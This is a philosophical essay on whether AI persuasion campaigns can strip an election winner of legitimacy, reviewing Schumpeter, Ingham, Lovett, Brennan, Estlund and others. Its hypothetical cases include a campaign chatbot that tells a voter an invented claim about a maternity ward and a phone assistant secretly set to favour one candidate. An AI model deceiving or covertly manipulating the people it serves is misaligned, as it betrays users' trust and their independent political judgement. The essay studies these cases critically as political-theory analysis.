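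Proceduralists have several replies. Christiano holds that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny hold that only democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others. Philip Pettit holds that only democracy protects citizens from domination. A simpler reply is that, unlike a coin toss, voting tends to pick the candidate most people think is best.

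These replies give elections a purpose beyond fairness, which an AI persuader might defeat without tampering with the count. If elections matter because they prevent subordination, it is a problem when one company's AI determines how a large share of citizens vote. The simpler reply gives no reason to question Hale's victory, because by polling day most voters thought Hale was the better candidate. The same would be true of any candidate most voters had come to prefer, by whatever means.

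### Elections as competition for power

Some theorists, such as the economist Joseph Schumpeter, expect much less of elections. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book, he attacked the idea that elections carry out the will of the people. He thought that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. He concluded that politicians and interest groups can largely create the opinions that elections record, and he called the result a "manufactured will". In his view they work as advertisers do but with more scope, because a pretty face on a poster can't sell a bad cigarette for long once smokers have tried it, and voters can rarely test a policy that way. He also thought that audiences were most obviously defenseless when an appeal came "cloaked in facts and arguments", and the chatbots in the British experiments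 were most persuasive when they argued that way.

Schumpeter defined democracy as a method in which people gain power "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote." This definition rules out competition by military insurrection but allows competition resembling what economists call unfair or fraudulent, because he thought that excluding the latter would leave an ideal that no country meets. Hale therefore won democratically in Schumpeter's sense. But Schumpeter's aim was to distinguish democracies from other regimes, and he said that he wanted "to understand and not to philosophize." His definition gives Hale a right to govern only if winning such a contest confers that right, which is the point in dispute.

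Sean Ingham's *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (2016) accepts this unflattering picture of voters but argues that they may still rule. His example is an autocrat whose adviser can convince him of anything about a policy's effect on unemployment. The autocrat still controls whether the policy goes ahead, which is why the adviser bothers to manipulate him. Similarly, Hale's campaign manipulates Nadia because she and the other voters decide who wins. But manipulation may deprive voters of control over things they care about more. Ingham compares them to a man who knows nothing about finance and takes bad advice from a self-serving adviser. The man controls his investments but not when he can retire, and Nadia might likewise control her vote but not what happens to her childcare.

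Ingham does set a limit. If the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy, the adviser would be the real ruler, so popular rule requires that no person or group has this dominating control over what the people want. He thinks competition usually prevents such control because rival parties' influence tends to cancel out, and he doesn't count occasional or marginal manipulation as dominating. His standard is hard to apply to a close race between two candidates, though. A persuader that can move only 1% of voters has a marginal influence on public opinion, but that can be enough to let an owner who could have used it for either side choose the president.

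Bagg gives a reason to value elections even when voters know very little, which Schumpeter's definition does not. He argues that elections make it harder for a faction to capture the state and use it for its own ends. A government that may lose the next election has to be careful about bending the rules, since its opponents could soon use the same tricks. On this view, the Clogger election did its job if Hale's party can still lose next time. Bagg worries that incumbents would want to control knowledge tests, and he would have the same worry about a power to cancel elections because voters reasoned badly. But his argument also implies that if a governing party had a persuader so good that it no longer feared defeat, elections would stop restraining it, however accurate the count. Bagg calls electoral democracy "profoundly insufficient" and wants a thicker conception of democracy.

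The political theorist Lisa Disch goes further than Schumpeter in one respect. She holds that representatives always help to form the preferences they represent, and Bagg cites her for the point that public opinion offers no "bedrock" to which they could simply respond. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that the persuader replaced voters' real preferences with artificial ones. Before Nadia talked to the chatbot, she cared about her mother's operation and her childcare but had never ranked them. If she had no ranking beforehand, Hale's campaign can't have distorted it, and Moss's campaign would have tried to get her to form one too. Some ways of forming a preference may still be better than others. A candidate who persuades Nadia that hospitals matter more, in a debate where Moss can answer, shapes her preference just as much as a chatbot that invents a vote. People could accept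 Disch's claim and still object only to the chatbot.

### The baseline argument

People who doubt that AI persuasion can make an election illegitimate often point out that other influences have always shaped votes. Advertisers sell candidates with music and flags. Parents, churches and schools form people's loyalties before they are old enough to vote, and parties then tell them what to think. Ingham cites an experiment by John Bullock in which more Republicans supported expanding Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after reading a false claim that their party supported it. If such influence makes a result illegitimate, few past elections were legitimate. Most people think many were, so the doubters conclude that AI persuasion can't make an election illegitimate either.

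The argument is strong against anyone who complains only that the persuader influenced voters, or that voters didn't reason well. In the experiments, chatbots moved people more than a video advertisement did, but that suggests only a difference of degree from older methods. Still, the argument works only if AI persuasion doesn't differ from older influences in a way that matters. A school usually shapes pupils years before anyone knows who will be on the ballot, and they hear many other views before they vote. Hale's persuader tries to sway one choice a few weeks before the vote, and adjusts its case to whatever the voter says. An attack advertisement is a closer comparison, though Moss can at least see it and reply.

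It also assumes that most past elections were legitimate, which a critic might reject. For a long time only men could vote in most democracies. People at the time considered this normal, but that hardly shows that an election could exclude women and still be fully legitimate.

*Democracy and the Academy* (Hrishikesh Joshi, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2026) starts from the common view that universal suffrage isn't enough for legitimacy. Philosophers who hold this view have mostly worried about the power of the rich over politics and public debate. Joshi argues that universities undermine the legitimacy of the political system as a whole, because they have enormous power over how the public sees things, answer to no electorate in practice, and are politically homogeneous. He draws this conclusion from each of three theories of legitimacy: republicanism, which objects to unaccountable power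 over people; public reason liberalism, which requires that reasonable people could accept the grounds for coercing them; and theories that rest legitimacy on consent.

Many readers will take this as a reason to distrust any theory that implies it. If professors can undermine legitimacy by teaching, it is hard to see why newspaper owners, film studios and large churches couldn't. A defender of Hale can say that this problem arises whenever legitimacy depends on where opinions come from. But Joshi objects only to power that is large, one-sided and unaccountable all at once. His concern is the legitimacy of the whole system, so he need not say that any particular president lacked the right to govern. Hale's persuader is one-sided, but a rival campaign works against it. The company that secretly set Nadia's phone assistant to favour Hale is more like Joshi's universities, since people ask its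 product about everything and few of them expect it to take sides.

### A drug in the water

A thought experiment tests whether a fair count and equal rights are enough to make an election legitimate. On election morning, a drug gets into the water supply and makes everyone vote for Hale. Nobody threatens anyone or prevents anyone from voting, and officials correctly count ten million ballots for Hale and none for Moss.

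Hardly anyone would think that Hale now had the right to govern. Hale would still seem to lack that right if the drug had leaked from a factory and neither campaign knew, so cheating can't be the whole explanation. Unfairness doesn't explain it either, because if the leak could just as easily have favoured Moss, the election was in effect a coin toss and treated all voters alike. A proceduralist could insist that Hale won legitimately, but would then have to say that the votes of ten million drugged people can give someone a right to govern, even though a coin toss can't.

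A better reply is that nobody really voted. Estlund describes a vote as an intentional contribution to the result, like a shot fired by a member of a firing squad. If the drug turned people into sleepwalkers, the marks on their ballots were no more votes than marks made by somebody else. Ingham's account gives a similar answer, because he denies that an autocrat in a coma controls anything, even if his officials would obey him if he were awake. The proceduralist can accept this while conceding almost nothing, since an election needs votes and the procedure therefore failed in an ordinary sense. The people who talked to Hale's chatbot, by contrast, knew that they were voting and meant to.

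The reply fails for a subtler drug that leaves people alert and merely makes Hale seem trustworthy. They read both manifestos, talk to their friends, find Hale's arguments more convincing and can explain their choice as well as most voters can. Their ballots are real votes, but it still seems wrong to say Hale won the right to govern. Ingham could object if somebody controlled the drug and could have aimed it at either candidate, and Bagg could object if a party could use it at every election. Neither objection covers a single accidental leak. To reject that result too, a proceduralist has to say that the procedure includes how people form their opinions, and that the leak interfered with that.

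This concession causes more trouble for the proceduralist, who now has to say which influences on opinion count as interference. One option is to separate messages, which people can consider and reject, from things like drugs that change people directly. An official could use a laboratory test to check for a drug without judging anyone's reasons. Clogger mostly sends messages, so Hale's victory would stand. But suppose a persuader learned to write messages that worked on everyone as reliably as the drug. Hale's right to govern would then depend on whether the influence reached people through their taps or their phones, and it is hard to see why that should matter.

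No existing persuader is nearly this effective. Even the AI that beat champion debaters left many people unconvinced, so Hale's defenders can reasonably say that voters who hear an AI's messages can still refuse, unlike the drugged voters. But the persuader's weakness doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the drug would still have decided the election if it had reached only 100,001 of Hale's voters, all of whom would otherwise have chosen Moss.

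### Thin and thick procedures

Two people can agree that a fair procedure is enough and still disagree about the Clogger election if they mean different things by "procedure". A thin procedure requires only procedural fairness, which the Clogger election has, while a thick one also sets conditions on how people form their opinions before they vote. The deliberative version of pure proceduralism is thick, because it counts results as legitimate only when discussion meets certain conditions. Peter's "pure epistemic proceduralism", a more specific example, requires among other things that different people's claims to knowledge get a fair hearing, so it matters how inclusive the discussion is and how thoroughly people have been able to criticise those claims. On a view like hers, the invented vote about the maternity ward is a defect in the procedure because it reached Nadia privately, where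 nobody from Moss's side could challenge it.

Part of the dispute is therefore about words. A thick proceduralist and someone who thinks legitimacy needs more than a fair procedure might both reject the drugged election for the same reason, and differ only over whether to call the leak a procedural failure. The label still matters, because much of the appeal of proceduralism is that it seems neutral on controversial values. Estlund argues that even majority rule isn't neutral, since letting votes affect the outcome already assumes that outcomes ought to respond to what people choose. A thick proceduralist assumes much more than that, and so can't dismiss a rival theory merely because it relies on contested values.

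Conditions on the campaign are also easier to check than conditions on how voters reason. A condition such as "voters must not have reasoned badly" again requires a judge whom everyone could reject, while conditions on the campaign don't, or at least not as obviously. An official could find out whether Hale's chatbot identified itself, whether the campaign kept its conversations, and whether Moss's side could see the claims in time to answer them. If the campaign met all these conditions, a thick proceduralist might well accept the 51 to 49 result, even if some voters had been gullible.

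The baseline argument applies here too. A canvasser's doorstep conversation is private and unrecorded, and few people think that this taints an election. One answer is that a campaign needs thousands of canvassers to reach millions of voters, and if it told them all to repeat a lie, some would refuse or talk to a journalist. An AI persuader can repeat the lie to everyone without anyone at the campaign having to say it. That is a reason to demand more openness from machines than from volunteers, but it explains only why secret lies are easier to tell, not why a lie that changes votes should affect the winner's right to govern. To explain that, a thick proceduralist needs a further value, perhaps voter competence or equal influence. The accidental drug case points first to democratic autonomy, because nobody lied or gained power over anyone, yet the voters' choice still seems not to have been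 their own.

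## Voters' autonomy as a condition of legitimacy

If drugged voters cannot give a candidate the right to govern, one possible explanation is that the choice of president was no longer theirs. Several philosophers develop this idea by treating democracy as a kind of autonomy. Just as an autonomous person shapes her own life, citizens can be joint authors of the laws and governments they live under. Democratic autonomy is the value of this joint authorship.

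### Good government that nobody really chose

Adam Lovett's *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (2020) starts from what he calls the pessimistic picture of voters, in which most people know little about politics, bend the evidence to favour their own side and take their opinions from politicians. He thinks this picture is close to the truth, and that the problem with such voters goes beyond the bad policies they may choose. He imagines a democracy whose voters know nothing about politics, reason terribly and believe whatever the political elite tells them, but whose elite happens to be competent and benevolent. Elections move members of the elite in and out of office, and whoever wins carries out the policies that are best for society. Lovett finds this country not very different from one with a benevolent dictator.

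He takes another case from the philosopher Jake Zuehl. A country replaces its legislature with an algorithm that produces better laws than people could. The citizens are perfectly equal, since none has any influence over the laws, but they seem to have given up something important. A less far-fetched example is an unchangeable constitution so detailed that it leaves the living almost nothing to decide. But Niko Kolodny, who explains democracy's value by the social hierarchies it prevents, thinks such a constitution is objectionable only if it has bad effects.

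The algorithm example suggests that it matters whether citizens influence their government at all. In the country with the benevolent elite, citizens' votes do decide who holds office. If something is missing there, it must be in how people come to vote as they do, which makes that country the better comparison for the Clogger election.

Kolodny could still appeal to equality, because an elite that forms everyone's opinions has more power than everyone else. Lovett replies that elected politicians already make the laws and command the army, and that these powers are much greater than their influence over opinion. If winning an election makes these powers acceptable, it should make the influence acceptable too. If it doesn't, the influence adds little to a much larger inequality. So inequality can't fully explain why a docile public is so disturbing. But Lovett assumes that the people who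 shape opinion hold office. The owner of an AI persuader might hold no office, and then influence over voters could be most of the owner's political power.

### Knowledge and independence

Lovett borrows from Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is part author of her life. It is good for her career, partner and home to result from her own intentions and not from chance or somebody else's will. To be part author of her life, she must also know what she is choosing. Lovett's example is a graduate deciding between banking and philosophy who knows only that one has something to do with money and the other with books. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates' policies or records is in the same position. What she needs to know depends on her values. If she cares most about abortion, she needs to know where the candidates stand on it, but hardly anyone needs to know their hair colour.

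Irrationality damages authorship because it undermines knowledge. Suppose the graduate believes she should join the bank because an astrologer told her to, and banking really would suit her better. Her belief is true, but she doesn't know that it is, and she is no better placed to choose than if she had no opinion. Lovett argues that ignorance also reduces autonomy when voters could inform themselves and choose not to. He compares them to a graduate who researches both careers thoroughly and then, just before the deadline, takes a pill that erases everything she learned. She chose her ignorance, but it still leaves her less able to choose a career autonomously.

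She also needs some independence from other people. Suppose the graduate is celebrating a good interview at the bank when she meets a stranger in a bar who is secretly competing for the same job. The stranger gets her to withdraw and commit to philosophy by stinging her pride. Lovett's general principle is that getting someone to believe or want something by exploiting her irrationality impairs her autonomy, while persuading her with good arguments that she weighs and accepts does not.

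A harder case is a master rhetorician who can convince you of anything but uses only good reasons to persuade you to eat your greens. Lovett is inclined to think that your autonomy still suffers, because the rhetorician could easily have chosen to persuade you of something false. On his view, an influence is harmless only if it could not easily have left you with a wrong belief or one based on bad reasons.

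These conditions don't fit the case of the leaked drug neatly, because Lovett describes independence as freedom from certain kinds of influence by other people, and nobody intended the leak. But chance, like another person's will, can keep voters from authoring a result, so he can still say that the accident, not the voters, produced the result.

### How millions of people can be authors together

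Many philosophers doubt that voting has much to do with autonomy, because almost no voter ever decides an election the way a person decides which career to pursue, and citizens could not each control the government at once. Lovett and Zuehl reply in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* that people are joint authors of something when it expresses an intention they share.

Lovett and Zuehl adapt their account of shared intentions from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Suppose you and your partner both intend to paint your house blue together. Your plans fit together, since you will do the front and back while your partner does the sides, and each of you is ready to do your part provided the other does. If the house turns blue as a result, you are its joint authors, although neither of you controlled the result alone. Larger groups, such as a marching band giving a performance, can be joint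 authors in the same way. For a political case, Lovett and Zuehl imagine Democrats in 1932 who share the aim of creating Social Security, the American state pension, and who vote for Franklin Roosevelt on the understanding that enough others will too. If their votes lead to the law, they are its joint authors.

Lovett and Zuehl argue that a vote for Roosevelt can be one of many partial causes of his victory even if he would have won without it. They also reject the objection that one share in millions is too small to be worth anything, because your authorship depends on how much the shared intention contributed to the victory, not on how much you contributed to that intention. An intention isn't weaker because millions of people share it, and in an election that is usually why it succeeds.

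Even if joint authorship is valuable, you would lose something if the whole country voted on whom you should marry. Lovett and Zuehl point out that you would often be outvoted, and that even when you got your way, the vote could easily have gone the other way.

They largely answer the objection about control, but few elections express shared intentions about policy as clearly as their 1932 example. Lovett notes in *Voter Motivation* that when researchers ask Americans what they like about the candidates, fewer than 20% mention any policy. Many vote on how well they expect a candidate to perform, for example on the economy. They can share authorship of the prosperity that follows, but not of the policies behind it. Others vote for a candidate because they belong to the same group, often a party. These voters bring about little more than the candidate taking office, and perhaps a small change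 in the group's standing. Voters in most elections therefore have less authorship than the ideal requires, even when nobody has used AI to persuade them.

### The argument against the Clogger election

Olierhoek (2021), in *Voter Manipulation in the Cybernetic Age*, a student thesis at Leiden University, argues that manipulation takes away the independence that voters need if their votes are to justify the state's coercive power. Combined with Lovett and Zuehl's account of authorship, this suggests an argument against Hale's victory:

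1. The persuader manipulated more than 100,000 of Hale's voters, who would otherwise have voted for Moss.
2. Voters whom someone has manipulated into a choice have not made it independently.
3. Voters who have not chosen independently are not authors of what their votes bring about.
4. Hale would have lost without those voters, so the citizens did not jointly author Hale's victory.
5. A candidate has the right to govern only if the citizens jointly authored the victory.
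6. Hale therefore has no right to govern.

Investigators would have to establish the first premise, and their finding would depend partly on which account of manipulation they used. On some accounts, only the invented vote about the maternity ward counts as manipulating Nadia, while on others leaving out the childcare cut does too.

The premises about independence and authorship are too absolute. Lovett says that knowledge and independence come in degrees, and that lacking them reduces a person's autonomy without necessarily ending it. Nadia believes a falsehood about the maternity ward, but she also knows that Hale would pay for more hip operations, so her vote is partly her own. If Hale delivers those operations, Nadia can claim some share in them, but she can't claim to have saved the ward, because Moss was never going to close it. Elsewhere Lovett says that when issue voters are badly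 informed, policies may match their intentions without expressing them.

The argument should therefore say only that the manipulated voters' choices were less fully their own, which makes it harder to reach a yes-or-no verdict on Hale. The usual solution is to set a threshold, which can be imprecise without being arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes mature enough to sign a contract, but a five-year-old clearly is not. The fully drugged electorate falls below any reasonable threshold for autonomy. In the Clogger election, though, about 99% of the voters may have been as independent as in any other year.

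Adding up everyone's autonomy also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose Hale had won by 70% to 30%, and the persuader had manipulated a million Hale voters who would otherwise have chosen Moss. About ten times as many people would have lost some independence as in the close election, but Hale would have won by 60% to 40% without the manipulation, and Hale's right to govern seems more secure. So if autonomy is to explain what is wrong with Hale's narrow victory, the argument has to be that people who were not acting independently decided the result, rather than that the electorate had less autonomy overall.

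This brings in the fourth premise. Nearly five million people chose Hale without the persuader's help. They contributed to the victory and may well have shared an intention to elect Hale, so on Lovett and Zuehl's account it is hard to deny that they are among its authors. A defender of the argument can compare this with ballot stuffing. If officials had forged the deciding votes, millions of real Hale voters would also have shared an intention and contributed to the result, but Hale would still have no right to govern. A legitimate election therefore requires that the larger group get its way, not just that the winning side include many authors.

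Democratic autonomy doesn't explain why the larger group should get its way. Lovett and Zuehl accept that people could be joint authors of policy under John Stuart Mill's scheme for giving educated people extra votes. They object to the scheme because it violates equality, which they treat as a separate value. The autonomy argument against Hale therefore also depends on equality. Manipulated votes matter because every vote should have equal weight and belong to the person who casts it.

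Taken literally, the fifth premise would mean that no president has authority over the people who voted for someone else, because they did not help to author the victory. Lovett and Zuehl admit that losers enjoy less self-government than winners. They add that today's losers have often won before, may have helped to author the policies both sides accept, and can be joint authors of the practice of deciding by vote. This last point allows a better version of the premise. Moss's supporters intended, together with everyone else, to let the citizens choose the president. If the citizens chose Hale, the losers got the procedure they wanted, though not the result. If a persuader in effect chose for the voters who made the difference, the losers did not get that procedure either, and they have a complaint even though nobody manipulated them.

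### Voters who already follow their leaders

If taking opinions from others undermines voters' independence, politicians were undermining it long before AI. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, George W. Bush wanted to let people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore did not. About 70% of the public supported the idea before the first debate. Afterwards, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position adopted it, while Bush supporters who had opposed investing became much more likely to favour it. Lovett takes this case from the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found clear evidence of politicians shaping opinion in seven of nine other cases. In an experiment by David Broockman and Daniel Butler, American state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them. Letters that only stated the legislator's position moved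 opinions, and adding more arguments made no further difference.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. When New Zealanders were considering a new flag, 30.5% of National Party voters and 27.5% of Labour voters moved towards their party leader's position, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters' Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*. In Jensen's (2025) survey experiment with more than 3,000 Danish voters, the 771 Social Democrats expressed more conservative opinions when their party took a conservative position and more liberal ones when it took a liberal position. This is close to Lovett's worry about the master rhetorician, since these voters could have ended up on either side. Nemčok (2025) found that voters adjust their preferences on welfare policy to match their party's line, which leaves them with fewer grounds for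 holding the party to account when it makes cuts.

Other findings suggest that voters are less docile than this. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* reports that the influence of a party's position on Americans' opinions fell by about half after three days. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. The messages persuaded both Republicans and Democrats even when their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, had taken the opposite side. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party positions barely change people's policy views when people encounter those positions in real news reports, which contain more information about the policy than the artificial texts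 in most experiments. In a study that the NOMIS Foundation describes, Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear information about a policy makes people less likely to follow their party, but urging them to think harder has no measurable effect.

Even if leaders shape many opinions, they don't necessarily decide elections that way. In the Social Security case, people had usually picked a candidate already and changed their view of the policy to fit. Lovett notes that voters who discover a disagreement with their preferred candidate more often change their minds about the issue than about the candidate. This influence weakens voters' authorship of policy, because a government that follows its supporters' opinions may be following opinions it gave them, but it doesn't change who wins. Hale's persuader changes who wins, if the first premise is true. So a critic can object to Hale's victory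 without claiming that every past president lacked the right to govern. However, party loyalty also affects votes, and many people never chose it very independently.

Lovett goes much further in *Democratic Failures and the Ethics of Democracy* (2024), which argues that the United States achieves self-rule and equality so poorly that its citizens have no moral obligation to obey its laws. He also concludes that citizens of a failing democracy are free of many of the norms that would bind them in a healthy one. Simone Chambers (2025), in *Beyond Deliberative Democracy*, objects that they might then be entitled to spread lies about their opponents and divide the country, which would make the failure worse. Hale's campaign could use Lovett's conclusion to defend its conduct in the Clogger election, arguing that voters had so little independence to begin with that the rules of fair competition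 no longer applied to it. A theory on which nearly every government lacks authority also gives no special reason to object to the government this election produced.

### When a machine gives good reasons

An AI persuader could also make voters more autonomous. In the balanced conversation, Nadia learns what both candidates would do about hospitals and childcare. Lovett thinks that arguments do not impair people's autonomy when they accept them because the reasons are good. If clear information also makes voters less dependent on their parties, a persuader that supplied it might increase their independence as well as their knowledge. If a million such conversations had decided the election, Hale's victory might reflect the voters' own intentions better than a victory won with slogans.

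By Lovett's test, Hale's chatbot may have impaired Nadia's autonomy even if it told her only truths. Like the master rhetorician, it might also have persuaded her with falsehoods, and Moss's campaign could have bought the same system to argue the other way.

That seems too strict. A good lawyer could argue either side of most cases, but a juror who listens to one, checks the evidence and agrees still thinks for herself. Nadia's autonomy depends on whether she could have caught the chatbot if it had lied. If she looks up Hale's hospital plan and finds that the chatbot described it accurately, her belief is reliable even though the chatbot isn't. If she accepts whatever it tells her, she is much closer to Lovett's listener, though the experiments suggest that few people are that helpless.

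Olierhoek suggests a different test, under which a voter has decided independently if she would stand by her decision after reflecting on it with full information about the influence and its purpose. Nadia might well pass this test in the balanced conversation, even if she learned that the campaign had tried hundreds of scripts on nurses. She might fail it in the household-bills conversation if she learned that the company had told her assistant to favour Hale. Under this test, machines can persuade people without making them less autonomous, as long as those people would stand by their decisions once fully informed about the persuasion. But like Christiano's and Tarsney's tests, it has trouble with undecided voters.

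### Losing a value and losing the right to govern

Even if the persuader did reduce democratic autonomy, it doesn't follow that Hale has no right to govern, just as a marriage isn't void merely because one partner was confused when choosing it. Lovett links autonomy to legitimacy cautiously. Following Anna Stilz, he suggests that the state's use of force is easier to justify when the laws express the people's autonomous will, so a lack of autonomy puts legitimacy at risk. His claim is about whole states, and one bad election leaves most of a country's laws unchanged.

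Lovett and Zuehl also separate the value of self-government from people's claim to it. Parents may owe their adult children the freedom to make their own decisions, even when those decisions aren't authentic. Citizens may likewise be owed democracy whether or not they will use it autonomously. On this view, Nadia keeps her right to have her vote counted after the persuader has deceived her, and officials who threw out her ballot to restore her autonomy would wrong her again.

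Her right to a vote does not settle what Hale may do with it. In the case of the graduate in the bar, the rival who manipulated her behaved badly, but he may still be entitled to the job, because the bank gave it to him and nobody had deceived the bank. In an election, the voters are in the bank's position because they give out the job. Suppose a hiring committee splits five to four, and one of the five relied on a reference the winning candidate had forged. Most people would want the committee to vote again. They would want the same if a clerk had put the wrong reference in the file by accident, so the reason can't only be that the candidate doesn't deserve to benefit from cheating. The committee had the authority to choose, and the deciding member was not really judging the candidates in front of her.

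This is the best reason to think that a winner can lose the right to govern because voters lost their autonomy, but it doesn't cover everything a persuader might do. If the candidate had only charmed the deciding member, or talked only about his strengths, few people would reopen the decision. The forged reference is like the invented vote about the maternity ward, and the charm is like much successful campaigning, by machines or by people. Few committees would vote again because a member had skimmed the files, although she may have known less about the candidates than the member who read the forgery.

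## Voters' competence as a condition of legitimacy

Some philosophers think an electorate must be competent before its choice can bind other people, because voters are in some ways like a jury. A defendant can insist on a careful jury because it can take away his liberty and he can't opt out, whereas a job applicant usually can't insist that every member of the hiring committee read the files carefully. The president whom voters elect will likewise have power over everyone who voted the other way, and over children and foreign residents who could not vote. If these philosophers are right, an AI persuader could threaten Hale's right to govern by making voters worse judges.

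### Brennan's competence principle

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, begins with three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway. The second hears some of the evidence but convicts because of wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third consists of Christians who convict the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks the government may not enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty or the same jurors decided all their other cases well. He generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

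The principle concerns how people decide, so a lucky guess does not satisfy it. In Brennan's example, a doctor asks a witchdoctor how to treat a patient's bronchitis. The witchdoctor throws alphabet soup into burning fat, and the letters spell the name of a drug. The doctor wrongs the patient by prescribing it, even if it turns out to be the right drug. Brennan thinks voters impose the same kind of risk on others if most of them choose a candidate at random, because of disreputable theories, or out of racism.

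In all of these bad electorates a majority votes badly, whereas the persuader in the Clogger election may have changed only 1% of votes. Brennan does think that some bad members can spoil a group's decision. He says that if some of the jurors who convicted a black defendant turned out to be rabid racists, this would undermine the jury's authority even though the others were reasonable. But nearly every large election fails that standard, with or without AI. Brennan comes close to accepting this, since he holds that universal suffrage as democracies now practise it is unjust. His principle is therefore little help to someone who thinks past presidents had the right to govern and Hale does not.

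Believing a lie also may not make a voter incompetent. If a prosecutor shows an attentive jury a skilfully forged receipt and the jury convicts, the defendant should get a new trial, but the jurors did their job. Nadia is in a similar position when she believes the invented claim about the maternity ward. Brennan counts misinformed decisions as incompetent, so his principle can cover her, but then her competence depends partly on what other people tell her. Susumu Cato (2025) goes further, arguing that reasonable voters who are not ignorant, even experts, can be incompetent when their information is asymmetric, even if none of it is misleading. The one-sided conversation may be an example, since a voter who hears only true things in Hale's favour could choose worse than one who hears nothing.

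*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* builds on Brennan's principle but makes the required level of competence depend on the stakes. Voters need to be more competent when the parties' policies are badly justified or when institutions such as a free press are weak. They need little competence to choose between sound parties in a well-run state. To show that the stakes can be high, the article cites a study that linked spending limits in England to nearly 45,000 more deaths than expected between 2012 and 2014. This view has an awkward result in the Clogger election. The same persuader making the same claims might leave Hale with the right to govern if Hale is moderate but not if Hale is dangerous, and the two sides would disagree about which of these Hale is.

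### Estlund's test: better than chance

David Estlund, who raised the coin-toss objection to pure proceduralism, asks less of voters than Brennan does. He explains his view, epistemic proceduralism, by comparing elections to jury trials. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner innocent may not release him, and neighbours may not punish a man whom a jury has acquitted. A verdict therefore has moral force even when it is wrong, but it would have little if trials convicted people at random. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that democratic decisions likewise bind people because the procedure tends to do better than chance. The procedure must also do better than any other that is acceptable to all qualified points of view.

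The test applies to the electorate as a whole. In Cato Unbound's *How Bad Are Voters* (2006), Estlund described it as "aggregate performance better than a random device". He is not much swayed by surveys in which voters fail political quizzes, because parents also do badly on quizzes about child development and nutrition, and that doesn't convince him that they generally do a lousy job as parents. But he accepts that an electorate of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would fail his test. If real voters fail it, he says, then either his theory is wrong or democracy does not confer authority, at least not yet.

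The test is about how well the procedure tends to work, so a single bad result can still bind people, just as the verdict of a properly run trial can bind even when it convicts an innocent person. Estlund's view therefore seems to favour Hale. Persuaders would become a problem if they decided many elections and mostly helped the worse candidate. Suppose that voters left to themselves would pick the better candidate in 60 elections out of 100. If persuaders decided half of all elections and helped good and bad candidates equally often, the better candidate would still win 55. But if the worse candidate won 70% of the elections that persuaders decided, the better candidate would win less often than in a coin toss once persuaders decided more than a third of elections.

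Brennan objects that "better than random" is too low a standard for decisions with such serious consequences, and he suspects that voters may not meet even that. If ignorant voters made random mistakes, the mistakes would largely cancel out and the informed minority would decide. But Brennan cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that voters make systematic errors about economics. He also cites Scott Althaus, who estimated that Americans' preferences would differ systematically from their actual ones if they all had full political knowledge. A persuader working for one candidate could add to such errors, because its false claims would tend to mislead voters in the same direction.

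### The argument from indoctrination

A voter who knows a great deal may still be a bad judge if nothing could change her mind. *Indoctrination and Democratic Legitimacy*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, uses this idea to argue that a free and fair election can have an illegitimate winner. It counts a person as indoctrinated only if she holds an "epistemically impactful" belief with an intellectually vicious dogmatic attitude. An impactful belief is presumably one that shapes many of her other beliefs, so a dogmatic opinion about football would not count. Heather Battaly (2018) defines dogmatism as an unwillingness to engage seriously with relevant alternatives to one's existing beliefs.

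Philosophers disagree about what else indoctrination involves. Beddor (2023) discusses a teacher who gets a pupil to believe that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. This doesn't seem to be indoctrination, perhaps because the teacher never intended the pupil to believe it uncritically. But a fervent Marxist teaching political philosophy seems able to indoctrinate a class without meaning to, so intent can't be essential. Chris Ranalli argues instead, in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, that indoctrination instils closed-minded belief through "epistemically insulating content", which includes a warning that it would be wrong to take the alternatives seriously. Such content need not be false or bypass the person's reasoning.

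The argument against the winner depends on epistemic agency, which a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as control over one's beliefs and how one forms and revises them. Indoctrinated people lack this control over the beliefs that determine their vote, so they are incompetent voters. If they elect a candidate, the result is illegitimate, however fair the election was otherwise. The comparison with a jury supports at least part of this. A juror who has irrevocably made up his mind before the defence speaks is unfit to convict, even if he can recite the prosecution's case perfectly. The argument therefore also applies to voters who pass Lovett's test of knowing what they are choosing.

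Dogmatism is common. Many people would never consider voting for the other party, and a partisan who talked herself into this attitude has no more control over her vote than one who learned it from a propagandist. If dogmatic votes are incompetent, many past winners probably owed their victories to incompetent votes. A defender of the competence condition could say that an election is illegitimate only if dogmatic voters decided it, but showing this requires working out how they would have voted with open minds. Battaly argues that closed-mindedness can even be a virtue in an "epistemically hostile" environment. A voter who receives forty messages a day from persuaders she can't check might be wise to ignore them all.

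The article also suggests, more speculatively, that democracy rewards indoctrination when information is cheap to distribute. This is plausible because persuasion wears off, as it did in the experiments with chatbots, and voters who remain open to argument can go back to the other side. A campaign that relies on ordinary persuasion therefore has to keep paying for it. Voters who have stopped listening to the opposition need much less attention, and AI makes it affordable to hold the long series of conversations that might get them to that point.

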